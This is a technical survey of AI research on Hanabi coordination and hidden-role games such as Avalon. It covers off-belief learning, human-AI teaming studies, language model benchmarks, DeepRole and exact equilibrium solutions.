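Off-belief agents are guaranteed to be compatible only if their designers choose the same π₀, temperature and number of levels. In theory, any π₀ that ignores private information leads to the same first level, so that choice matters little. The number of levels matters more. Fukushima and colleagues paired a level-one agent with a level-five partner and looked at cards that the level-one agent played even though no hint had pointed to them. In one seating order, these cards failed 19.5 percentage points more often than expected from literal information. The partner would probably have pointed to the cards if they had been playable, but a level-one agent draws no conclusion from the missing hint.

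The agents also cannot adjust to a partner during a game. Hu and colleagues consider this a major difference from people, who can establish a convention as they play. They add that people choose discards partly to be predictable, and that off-belief learning doesn't capture this.

Off-belief learning had the best cross-play score in two-player Hanabi until Forkel and colleagues surpassed it with high-entropy PPO, which requires neither a belief model nor several levels of training. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether cross-play scores would hold up between agents programmed by different people, by varying the training code for Other-Play in the game Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners trained by the same version of the code and 4.85 with partners trained by other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. They did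 not test off-belief learning, which they left for future work. It may be more sensitive to differences in code, because each developer would also have to build a belief model, and errors in that model carry over to later levels.

Unlike methods that only suppress arbitrary conventions, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives agents a signal from the game in progress, namely what they are both paying attention to. This can help them coordinate even when the game has no symmetries left to exploit.

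## How well do learned agents and language models play Hanabi with people and with each other?

Hu and colleagues tested their Other-Play agent with people as well as with other agents. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each member played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, so neither agent had easier deals.

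Under lenient scoring, people averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The teams lost all their lives in 45 per cent of the Other-Play games and 85 per cent of the self-play games. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. If the two agents were equally good, a split this favourable to Other-Play would occur about 0.4 per cent of the time.

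Hu and colleagues chose a self-play agent that averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so it was not an especially weak baseline for this comparison. It scored almost 12 points lower with people.

The test was small, each person played with each agent only once, and no experts took part, so it cannot show how strong players would fare or whether people would learn to work with either agent over several games. The Other-Play score was also close to what rule-based programs had already achieved. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives 15 as the best average for a rule-based program playing with people, and 17 as the average for pairs of people on the website hanab.live. Different people played in each case, so the comparison is rough.

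### What people score and what they prefer

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) measured whether people enjoyed and trusted their partnership with an agent, which a team's score does not show. The 29 participants each played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program, without knowing which was which. They rated each game on a seven-point scale and compared the two partners at the end.

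Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Only the question about mental effort had no clear winner, possibly because several people found the Other-Play agent undemanding after they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

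Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner.

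A sample of 29 is too small to show that the two agents score equally well with people. Testing one agent of each kind also cannot show that people dislike learned agents in general, and a larger experiment found that they do not. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiment, in which 241 people each played four games with each of two agents from a set of eight. The first game with each agent was practice and was not counted. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings for teamwork.

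This time, participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. Siu and colleagues write that this largely supports the earlier finding, but it looks more like a failure to replicate it. The change could be due to a less experienced group of participants, since novices in the 2021 study also rated the two similarly.

The 2025 experiment confirmed that scores are a poor guide to which agents people prefer. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with unrelated agents did not correlate significantly with its rating.

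Obvious blunders seem to matter more. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a known playable card one percentage point more often would lower an agent's rating by nine points out of 35. That figure extrapolates well beyond the data, because no agent except the random one made such discards more than about 0.5 per cent of the time on average. With only seven agents left in the comparison, it is also hard to separate the effect of these blunders from other differences between the agents.

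Neither experiment included human partners for comparison. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based program and two with a learning agent. The study used these games to help develop a questionnaire about cooperative partners.

People also find unfamiliar partners difficult. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that agents trained on human games outscored human experts when both played with a range of strangers. Each expert had played for more than 500 hours. The agents had random usernames and paused longer over uncertain moves to hide that they were programs. The experts did better than the agents when their partner was another expert, though each group played few games. Many advanced players also rarely play the two-player game and usually play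 with people they know.

### Artificial partners built from human games

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, offer a substitute: four programs that play like people, two for the two-player game and two for the three-player game. They built each of these human proxies in two stages:

1. A network learned to predict a person's next move from records of games on hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three. This kind of imitation is called behavioural cloning.
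2. The network then practised with copies of itself, using PPO, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator's choices.

The second stage minimises

(1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · D_KL(π_imitator ‖ π_proxy)

where L_PPO is the usual PPO training loss, D_KL measures how far the proxy's action probabilities differ from the imitator's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Imitation alone produces fragile players because one unusual move can lead to positions that people rarely reach. The two-player imitators lost all their lives in 11 to 18 per cent of self-play games, and the three-player ones in 66 to 76 per cent. After the second stage, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent for all four proxies.

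The proxies still resemble people in some respects. In the two-player game they picked the person's actual move 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the imitators, and they gave hints roughly as often as people do. But Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested them with people, a test they call the ultimate validation. The proxies also represent one community of players, who follow a published collection of strategies called the H-group conventions.

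Researchers who enter the challenge register their experiment in advance and have their agent play 1,000 games with the proxies through an online interface. The researchers can train on only 3,079 of the human games, which encourages methods that need little human data. The table gives the first results, under strict scoring.

| Agent | 2 players: mean | 2 players: median | 3 players: mean | 3 players: median |
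|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Trained with an imitator as partner | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Trained with a population of self-play agents | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Imitation, then PPO with the penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play PPO | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
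| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Human proxies with each other | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

The off-belief agent came first in the two-player game without using any human data. It scored 21.04 with the proxies, well above the 16.76 that off-belief agents averaged with Clone Bot, an earlier imitator of human players. The proxies recover better from unfamiliar positions than a pure imitator does, which may explain much of the difference.

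More human data would probably help the other methods. An agent that practised with an imitator of all the two-player games averaged 22.59, almost as much as the proxies score with each other. This test favoured the agent, since the same games were used to build the proxies. An agent can also predict people well and still cooperate with them poorly. The imitator trained on the small public set predicted human moves better than any other entrant but had the lowest average score.

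DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, had a median score of 0 in the two-player game, so it lost all its lives in at least half its games. Its average rose from 5.43 to 9.91 when Dizdarević and colleagues described the H-group conventions in its instructions. At least half of the games with this description scored 0, so the rest must have averaged at least 19.8. With three players, the description made almost no difference, and the model had the highest average of the entrants. But it led the next best by only about half a point and played just 100 games per setting.

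### R3D2 and changing team sizes

Most learned Hanabi agents can play with only one team size. A standard network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, but a two-player game has 20 possible actions and a five-player game has 48, because there are more teammates to hint to. R3D2, which Sudhakar and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses Q-learning with a network that processes a written description of the game. Text can describe a game of any size, so what the network learns with one team size can carry over to another.

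Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* that R3D2 scores at least 20 points in self-play with two to four players and about 18 with five. Specialist agents score higher in self-play but need separate training for each team size. In cross-play, R3D2's score falls from above 20 points with two players to about 15 with five.

### Seventeen language models

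Large language models learn to predict text from large collections of writing, so they may already have learned the rules of Hanabi and some advice on how to play it. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 of these models without further training and scored the games leniently. Each model played ten games at each team size from two to five, with a separate copy of the model in every seat. All the models played with the same decks.

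Ramesh and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt, the text that a model receives before each move, and named them after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories.

- *Watson* describes the current position, including the cards in the other hands and what hints have directly told each player.
- *Sherlock* adds every colour and rank that each card could still have according to the hints. It also includes strategy advice and tells the model to work out probabilities before it moves.
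- *Mycroft* removes these lists of possibilities. The model must keep its own notes on what each player knows and update them from turn to turn.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally averaged more than 13 points even with the Watson prompt, while the other models averaged less than 10. With the Sherlock prompt, the best reasoning models scored about 15 to 18, depending on team size. Grok-3-mini, for example, averaged 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four.

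The added detail in the Sherlock prompt helped some models and hurt others. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by only 0.6. It lowered the scores of all but one of the models without built-in reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost 4.1 points. These models often made errors when they had to calculate probabilities, and some also got the rules wrong. One played a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2, on the grounds that this would add three points.

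Even the strongest models had difficulty keeping track of the game. Compared with their scores in Sherlock, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower in Mycroft, Grok-3-mini 2.1 lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 lower each. A model that fails to track how cards shift after a play may apply an old hint to the wrong card, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean it misread its partner's intentions.

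Test conditions also greatly affect the scores. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in the two-player game with a simple prompt, while an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, reported only 6. DeepSeek-R1's score of 5.43 with the human proxies is not directly comparable with these results either, because the partner and the scoring rule were both different. With ten games per team size, small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

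Comparisons with people have a similar problem, because the gap between models and people depends heavily on whose games are counted. Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 scores that players had logged on the website BoardGameGeek. The best models scored close to the lower quartile, the score that three quarters of the human games matched or beat. People may be less likely to log a bad game, and a similar bias led Bard and colleagues to avoid a human baseline. The two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released have an average score of 23.37, and none scored below 13.

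The 17 models date from 2024 and 2025. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to what the models of 2026 can do.

### Mixed teams of language models

Ramesh and colleagues also tested mixed teams, with one Grok-3-mini and o4-mini in the remaining seats, using the Mycroft prompt. Across team sizes, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two. In the five-player game, replacing one o4-mini with Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points.

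The language models differ sharply from self-play agents, whose scores collapse when they play with partners from other training runs. But Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of language models and call the evidence preliminary.

They also suggest, on weak evidence, that language models may adapt to different team sizes better than specialist agents. The language models' scores fall less than R3D2's as teams grow, but the language models were playing with copies of themselves, while R3D2's scores come from cross-play. In self-play, R3D2 loses only about two points between the smaller teams and the five-player game.

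### Training a small model

Ramesh and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has four billion adjustable parameters. They first fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini, which raised its score by about 21 per cent.

One opening position showed the change. Every stack was empty and the partner held two 1s. Before training, the model reasoned that hints were redundant because the partner could see its own hand, which contradicts the basic rule of Hanabi. It then hinted 3s, which were not useful yet. After training, it hinted 1s, and its partner played one.

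Reinforcement learning worked better. In a separate run, the small model trained on about 6,000 positions from o3's games, with rewards based on another language model's ratings of the possible moves. Its average with the Sherlock prompt rose by 7.5 points, or 156 per cent, which implies an increase from about 4.8 to 12.3. With the Mycroft prompt, it gained 6.6 points, from about 1.7 to 8.3. With both prompts, it scored about three points less than o4-mini. Ramesh and colleagues tested it on new decks, but ran only five games per team size.

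Some of the improvement carried over to another cooperative task. In a guessing game, ten players each choose a number without seeing the others' choices, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The group learns only whether its total is too high or too low. The trained model won 73.0 and 71.5 per cent of games in two rounds of testing, up from 61.0 and 60.5. The game has no hints about hidden cards, so the gain cannot come from learning Hanabi conventions. Better use of feedback or more consistent reasoning could explain it.

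### Do language models share conventions?

Language models might cooperate with strangers because they have learned from similar text. Many were probably trained on the same Hanabi strategy guides and discussions, and on many examples of people trying to be helpful, so they could share some conventions without training together. Self-play agents have no such common source, but their private conventions let them score higher with familiar partners than language models do.

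This explanation is plausible but still needs testing. DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled its two-player score when its prompt described the H-group conventions, so it apparently wasn't making full use of them before. Even with the conventions in its prompt, it scored lower with the two-player human proxies than an ordinary self-play agent did. Ramesh and colleagues also found that different models often adopted different strategies given the same prompt.

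The mixed teams might instead have succeeded because the models had few conventions to disagree about. Level-one off-belief agents, for example, score almost as well with partners from other training runs as with their own, because they take hints literally. Or the models might reason well enough to work out during the game what a partner means. In that case, a stronger model would improve a mixed team even if its partner had learned from very different text.

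An experiment could separate the effect of shared conventions from general ability by controlling the models' training text. Researchers could fine-tune several copies of one model on guides to one set of Hanabi conventions, and other copies on guides to a different but equally effective set. They would first check that both groups scored equally well with partners from their own group, then pair models from different groups. These mixed teams should score much worse if cooperation depends on shared training text. If the models can adapt to a partner's conventions as they play, mixed teams should score only slightly worse and improve during a game.

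That experiment would show what effect shared text can have, but not how much existing models rely on it. To test existing models, researchers could repeat Fukushima and colleagues' comparison of actual failure rates with the rates expected from literal information. If the two rates were close, the models would be making little use of conventions, regardless of the text they were trained on.

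## What does strong play look like when some players must hide their role?

A Hanabi player tries to tell its partner as much as possible through its moves, while a hidden opponent in a social deduction game tries to reveal nothing about its role. The hidden opponent also has to do enough damage to win, which often reveals its role. Game theorists have calculated the best balance exactly for small versions of Avalon. DeepRole, a learning agent from 2019, finds a good balance through self-play and search.

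### Concealment as a belief update

Suppose one of five players is a hidden opponent. An observer who knows nothing else gives each player a suspicion of 0.2. Innocent players take a certain suspicious action 10 per cent of the time, and the opponent takes it 50 per cent of the time. When a player takes the action, Bayes' rule gives

P(opponent | action) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.56

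The Bayesian action decoder makes the same kind of update to its public belief, but about cards instead of roles. A second suspicious action would raise suspicion to 0.86. But if the opponent takes the action only 10 per cent of the time, exactly as innocent players do, the two rates cancel out and suspicion stays at 0.2.

Imitating the majority limits how much harm an opponent can do if the suspicious action is also the harmful one. If an opponent takes that action with probability q, suspicion of it after one such move is q/(q + 0.4). A player that always does harm therefore reaches 0.71 after one move, while a perfect imitator does harm only one time in ten. Suspicion also matters less near the end of the game, because the others have fewer chances to act on it. A strong opponent therefore tends to save its harmful moves until they matter most.

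The innocent majority can make hiding harder by changing how they play. If they never took the suspicious action, an opponent who took it even once would be exposed. *Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026) applies this idea to The Traitors, a television game much like Werewolf. The innocent players know nothing about each other, so they can do no better than eliminate someone at random. But if each of them votes at random, the Traitors can all vote for the same innocent player without anyone being able to tell. Knight instead has every player vote for the next surviving player in a fixed circle, so that any other vote stands out and the group can punish it. With three Traitors who vote together, this makes the innocent players about four times as likely to win as random voting does. With four Traitors, it makes them 62 to 84 times as likely.

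The rule fails in the last rounds because punishment comes too late, so Knight has the players return to random voting there. In his blog post *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026), he leaves open whether anyone could persuade a real group to adopt the rule.

### The rules of Avalon

In five-player Avalon, three Resistance members play against two Spies. One Resistance member is Merlin, who knows who the Spies are, and one Spy is the Assassin. The game has up to five missions, with teams of two, three, two, three and three players, in that order. If a majority rejects a proposed team, the next player proposes another. In the version that Serrino and colleagues use, the Spies win if the group rejects five proposals in a row. Resistance members on a mission must choose success, but Spies may choose success or failure. The players learn how many team members chose failure, but not which ones. The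 Spies win if three missions fail, or if three succeed but the Assassin then correctly identifies Merlin.

If everyone expects Spies to sabotage every mission they join, a two-player mission that succeeds proves that both its members are loyal. In a correction to a blog post about the game without Merlin, Panchekha describes a better plan for the Spies, in which they let every two-player mission succeed and sabotage every three-player mission they can. The Resistance then learns nothing from the small missions and has to win one of the three large ones by sending exactly the three loyal players. There are ten possible trios and three attempts, so the Resistance wins 3 times in 10.

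Merlin also has a role to hide. *Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance* (Chuchro, 2022) studied records of almost 6,000 five-player games from the website ProAvalon, in versions with two additional special roles. When three missions had succeeded, human Assassins named Merlin correctly 44.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for a random guess among the three loyal players. A simple classifier that used only the proposals, votes and mission results reached 45.9 per cent. It relied on how often a player voted correctly, how often the player proposed a team without Spies, whether the player's first proposal was correct, and who first proposed the entire loyal team.

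The classifier and the human Assassins seem to have used different clues. In one set of 455 games, both were right in 96, only the person was right in 109, and only the classifier was right in 112. Two unrelated guessers with the same accuracy would both be right about as often. The records do not include the players' chat, which could explain part of the difference.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

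DeepRole chooses its moves by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which earlier poker programs also used. CFR plays a game against itself many times and shifts each decision towards the actions that would have turned out better. It keeps separate records for each information set, a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. For an ordinary Resistance member at the start of Avalon, one information set contains every possible assignment of roles to the other four players.

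For each information set I and action a, the program stores a regret r, which it updates on every iteration:

r(I, a) ← max( r(I, a) + v(I, a) − v(I), 0 )

Here v(I) is the value of the player's current strategy, and v(I, a) is the value of the same strategy changed so that the player always takes action a in I. On the next iteration, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret. DeepRole uses a variant called CFR+, which keeps every regret at or above zero.

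Suppose a Spy on a mission starts by choosing failure and success equally often. In this invented example, failure is worth 0.2 and success 0.6, so the Spy's current strategy is worth 0.4. The regret for success rises to 0.2 and the regret for failure stays at 0, so the Spy always chooses success on the next iteration. The other players have also changed their strategies by then, and failure is now worth 0.8 and success 0.5. The regret for failure rises to 0.3 while the regret for success stays at 0.2, so the Spy now chooses failure 60 per cent of the time. CFR can therefore arrive at a mixture of harmful and harmless moves without a programmer specifying one.

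The values are called counterfactual because they are weighted only by the probability that chance and the other players contribute to reaching I, leaving out the probability that the player's own strategy contributes. If that were included, a player would stop learning about any position its current strategy avoids.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies over all iterations approaches an equilibrium. The proof does not extend to games with more players, so Serrino and colleagues had to test by experiment whether the method works in Avalon.

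### How DeepRole reasons about roles

DeepRole keeps a probability for every complete assignment of roles. There are 60 of these, since Merlin can be any of five players, the Assassin any of the remaining four, and the other Spy any of the remaining three. After a public history h, the probability of an assignment ρ is

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) · 1(ρ is possible given h) · Π πᵢ(h, ρ)

The first term is the starting probability, 1/60. The product multiplies the probabilities that each of the five players would have made its moves if ρ were true. Keeping whole assignments lets the program represent links between players, such as "if Anna is a Spy, then Ben is not".

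Serrino and colleagues call the middle term deductive reasoning, and note that poker programs can do without it because every action in poker is public. Suppose a two-player mission fails. The program's calculation for each player separately doesn't rule out that both were loyal, but two loyal players would both have chosen success, and the mission would have succeeded. DeepRole therefore sets the probability of every assignment in which both are loyal to zero, which removes 18 of the 60. The program also deduces secret actions where it can. If a mission fails and an assignment has only one Spy on the team, then under that assignment the Spy must have chosen failure.

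Running CFR to the end of the game would take far too long. Serrino and colleagues estimate that five-player Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ information sets, although their formula, 160²⁵, comes to about 10⁵⁵. DeepRole instead searches only as far as the next proposal and uses a neural network to estimate each player's expected payoff from there. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of successful missions, failed missions and proposals already rejected in the round.

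DeepRole's network estimates the probability that the Resistance wins under each of the 60 assignments, and the program calculates every player's value from those estimates, whereas an ordinary network of this type would estimate the values directly. If wins count as 1 and losses as −1, an assignment with a probability of 0.15 and a 96 per cent chance of a Resistance win contributes 0.15 × (0.96 − 0.04) = 0.138 to the value for a loyal player and −0.138 to the value for a Spy. The network needs only 60 estimates, compared with the 300 that Serrino and colleagues count for earlier designs, and the players' values are always consistent with each other.

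Training started from the end of the game and worked backwards. For each of the 45 parts, the program generated 120,000 random situations, solved each with 1,500 iterations of CFR, and trained the network on the results. The networks for late positions then supplied the values needed to solve earlier ones. Training took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and used no human games.

### DeepRole against other programs

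Serrino and colleagues compared DeepRole with five other programs, including a rule-based player called LogicBot, an agent trained by CFR on a simplified version of the game, and two that search by random simulation. They filled four seats with various mixtures of agents and compared win rates with DeepRole or another program in the fifth seat, simulating over 20,000 games per mixture. DeepRole usually had the higher win rate, and it always did when the other four seats included at least two copies of DeepRole.

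They also treated the choice of program as a game in which a population of players gradually switches to whichever programs win more often. From most starting mixtures of DeepRole, LogicBot and the simplified CFR agent, the population ended up using only DeepRole.

The same kind of test showed that both of DeepRole's new components help. The version without the win-probability layer was weaker than the full program, and its network needed more training data and made larger errors on new situations. Removing the deductive step as well produced the weakest version. Running more iterations during play also helped, but less decisively, because once most players used any one of the 10-, 30- or 100-iteration versions, the other two could not displace it.

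### DeepRole against people

DeepRole then played on ProAvalon in 2,189 games that mixed people and agents. Everyone knew which players were programs. People could chat freely, but DeepRole neither wrote nor read messages, so it communicated only through its proposals, votes and mission results. The table gives the fifth player's win rate.

| Fifth player's side | DeepRole with four DeepRole agents | Person with four DeepRole agents | DeepRole with four people | Person with four people |
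|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 46.9% | 38.8% | 60.0% | 48.1% |
| Resistance | 34.4% | 25.6% | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| Spy | 65.6% | 57.8% | 67.4% | 59.7% |

In groups with four DeepRole agents, a fifth DeepRole agent clearly did better than a person. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is based on thousands of results. But the comparison favours DeepRole, because the other four agents used the strategy it had trained with and could not answer a person in the chat.

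The more interesting comparison, in which DeepRole played with four people, covers only 80 games. DeepRole's lead of 12 points is about twice its standard error, but it was a Spy in 43 of those games, or 54 per cent, while people were Spies 40 per cent of the time, and Spies win more often in this game. If DeepRole had also been a Spy 40 per cent of the time, its win rate would have been about 57.8 per cent, and its lead of just under 10 points would be less than two standard errors. The difference is not statistically significant for either side alone. The results suggest that DeepRole was at least as good as the average player on the site, but they only weakly support the claim that it outperforms people as both a teammate and an opponent.

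Players who posted commentary on their games noticed some skilful concealment. In one game, a DeepRole agent playing Merlin voted against teams it knew had no Spies, which annoyed its human teammate but made it look uninformed, and the Resistance won. In another, a human Merlin kept proposing teams without Spies, and the DeepRole Assassin identified him. These are only two games, but they fit the trade-off the method is meant to handle, between using hidden knowledge and concealing it.

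### Why ordinary equilibria fit badly

DeepRole's results show only how well it played relative to the programs and people in its games. Finding the best a team could possibly do requires a definition of ideal play, and Carminati and colleagues argue that the usual definitions don't work for hidden-role games.

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, a team can be stuck with a poor plan, just as Hanabi agents can be stuck with hints that nobody uses. The usual remedy is to let each team agree on a plan in private before the game. But in Avalon, players aren't assigned to teams until they receive their roles, so the players who become Spies also know any plan that all the loyal players know.

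Carminati and colleagues therefore let the majority choose its strategy first and assume that the minority knows it and responds as well as it can. The value of the game is

max over x of ( min over y of u(x, y) )

where x is the majority's joint strategy, y the minority's, and u the majority's expected result. They treat each person as two players who share a seat, one who acts if the person is loyal and one who acts if not. The teams are then fixed, but the others still can't tell which of the two is acting.

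The order in which the two sides choose their strategies matters a great deal. If the minority had to commit first, the loyal players could agree on a long random password and all announce it at the start. The minority could not have prepared for it, so all its members would be exposed at once. They can hide only if they know how loyal players behave, which imitation also required in the five-player example above.

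### Public and private messages

A small game shows how much depends on how players can communicate. One of n players is secretly the adversary. All of them choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the majority wins only if all n choices match, including the adversary's. Without communication, the majority wins with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 1 in 16 with five players. Public messages do not help, because the adversary hears them too, can judge which number the others are more likely to choose, and picks the opposite.

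If players can also send private messages, the majority's chance rises to 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 6 with five players. A trusted mediator could choose at random from the 12 rows of five 0s and 1s in which at most one digit differs from the rest, and privately tell each player one digit. An adversary who receives a 0 knows that six rows are equally likely. In four of them, one of the other four players has a different digit from the rest, so the majority has already failed. In the remaining two, the other players all have 0 or all have 1. The adversary has to oppose them but cannot tell which number they have, so whatever it does, the majority wins in one of the six rows.

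The majority gives up most of its chances to keep the adversary uncertain. The timing of messages also matters. If the five players choose in turn, they can publicly announce a number after the first has chosen. This raises the chance from 1 in 16 to at least 1 in 10, because the first player may be the adversary and can no longer react.

### Reducing the game to two players

The mediator is the key to solving larger games. Carminati and colleagues prove that if a trusted mediator exists, the majority loses nothing by following a simple routine at every turn:

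1. Each loyal player privately tells the mediator everything it has observed.
2. The mediator recommends an action to each player, including the hidden opponents, since it may not know who they are.
3. Each loyal player follows the recommendation.

The opponents can lie to the mediator and ignore its advice, but they gain nothing from a lie that no loyal player could have told, because it would expose them, so only a limited set of lies needs to be considered. If the opponents also act as a single player, the game becomes a two-player zero-sum game between them and the mediator, for which CFR has the guarantee it lacks in ordinary Avalon. If the original game has |H| positions and k opponents, the new one has at most |H|ᵏ⁺¹ positions.

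Players don't need a real mediator if more than half of them are loyal and they can send private messages. They can use secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic procedures that let a group jointly calculate a result without any minority learning more than its own share of the output. *Mechanically Solving Avalon* (Ben, 2017) gives a pen-and-paper version. Everyone secretly writes a list. Merlin's list names the loyal players, and the ordinary Resistance members write gibberish. Someone then shuffles the lists to hide who wrote them. At most three are readable, Merlin's and one from each Spy. The group follows one until a mission fails, then moves on to another. At most two missions can fail before only Merlin's list is left, so the Resistance always completes three. The Assassin still has a 1 in 3 chance of guessing Merlin, so the Resistance wins two thirds of the time.

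Carminati and colleagues also ask how much a majority can lose because the roles are hidden. They define the price of hidden roles as the majority's value in the game with public teams divided by its value with hidden teams. If the majority is certain to win when teams are public, this ratio is at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely set of teams, because the majority can always guess that set and play as if the guess were right. In some games the majority can do no better, such as one where the loyal players win only if they all name the correct teams. With five players and two Spies, there are ten equally likely pairs of Spies, so the ratio can be as high as 10. In Avalon without Merlin it is 3.3, because the Resistance gets three attempts.

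### Exact solutions of Avalon

Carminati and colleagues used this reduction to solve several versions of Avalon exactly, assuming that players can send private messages. Mordred is a Spy whom Merlin cannot identify. Percival is a Resistance member who sees Merlin and a Spy called Morgana but doesn't know which is which. The final column shows the chance that the Assassin names Merlin after three successful missions.

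| Special roles | Resistance wins, 6 players | Resistance wins, 5 players | Three missions succeed, 5 players | Merlin named, 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | no Merlin |
| Merlin | 75.0% | 66.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 52.5% | 41.0% | 66.9% | 38.7% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 29.1% | 27.8% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | not solved | 55.8% | 90.5% | 38.3% |

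The first two rows match values that Paul Christiano worked out by hand in 2018, and the five-player figures also agree with the short arguments by Panchekha and Ben. For most of the other versions, the best strategies mix many options in proportions that nobody could easily follow. For instance, the Resistance's exact chance of winning with Merlin and one Mordred is 731/1782.

In the version with two Mordreds, Merlin cannot see either Spy and so has no useful knowledge, but the Spies still win if they identify Merlin. In the Spies' best plan, neither claims to be Merlin, so the mediator receives only the true claim and knows that one player, A, is loyal. It randomly labels the others B to E and sends ABC, ABD and ABE on the three large missions. Two of the other four players are loyal, which makes six possible loyal trios. The mediator tries three of them, so it finds the correct one half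 the time.

Player B goes on every mission as a decoy. If the first mission succeeds, the Spies have learned nothing about which of the three loyal players is Merlin, and they guess correctly one time in three. If a later one succeeds, they know that Merlin is A or B and guess correctly half the time. The Resistance therefore wins with probability

1/6 × 2/3 + 2/6 × 1/2 = 5/18 = 27.8 per cent

Any three different trios that include A would be equally likely to contain the correct one. But if the mediator sent ABC and then ADE, a success on the second mission would give Merlin away, because only A was on both. Hiding Merlin well doesn't hurt the Resistance here, provided it plans the missions with the Assassin in mind. When players report their roles, the Spies hide by acting exactly like ordinary Resistance members.

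Even a Merlin who knows nothing helps the Resistance. Without the role, the Resistance would complete three missions 30 per cent of the time. If adding Merlin only gave the Assassin a blind guess, the Resistance would win 20 per cent of games. It wins 27.8 per cent because the role identifies one loyal player whom the mediator can trust. Carminati and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the effect is larger. Two of the players are loyal, and they win if the group elects either of them. If their cards are identical, they succeed at most two thirds of the time. If their cards carry different labels, everyone announces a label, and the group elects a player whose label nobody else has claimed. The adversary can copy only one of the labels, so the loyal players always win.

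### What exact solution adds, and where it stops

The exact value of the game DeepRole played, with Merlin and no other special loyal role, is a 66.7 per cent win rate for the Resistance. The Resistance won 34.4 per cent of games among five DeepRole agents and 40.3 per cent of games among five people. An agent can therefore beat other programs and typical players and still have a lot of room for improvement, at least for a team that can communicate in private.

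DeepRole could not send messages, and nobody has calculated the best possible result for silent players, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from its strategy and how much from its silence. Carminati and colleagues prove that computing the value of a hidden-role game is NP-hard when players cannot communicate privately, so no known method can solve all such games efficiently. The computation also becomes hard if the opponents cannot coordinate perfectly. Their solutions also do not show how to exploit opponents who make mistakes. Doing so is useful against people, but DeepRole's search does not specifically aim for it either.

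The size of the game is another limit. To solve Avalon, Carminati and colleagues had to prove that many decisions do not affect the result. For example, the mediator can dictate every team, which makes the votes irrelevant, and in the five-player game the two small missions can be skipped. This cut the number of positions from about 10⁵⁶ to around 10⁸ or fewer. Approximately solving the largest version they solved took less than ten minutes on a 64-processor machine, while exact values took hours or tens of hours. The six-player game with Percival and Morgana was still too large. With seven players there are three Spies, and in some versions they may not know each other's exact roles, so the program could no longer treat them as a single adversary.

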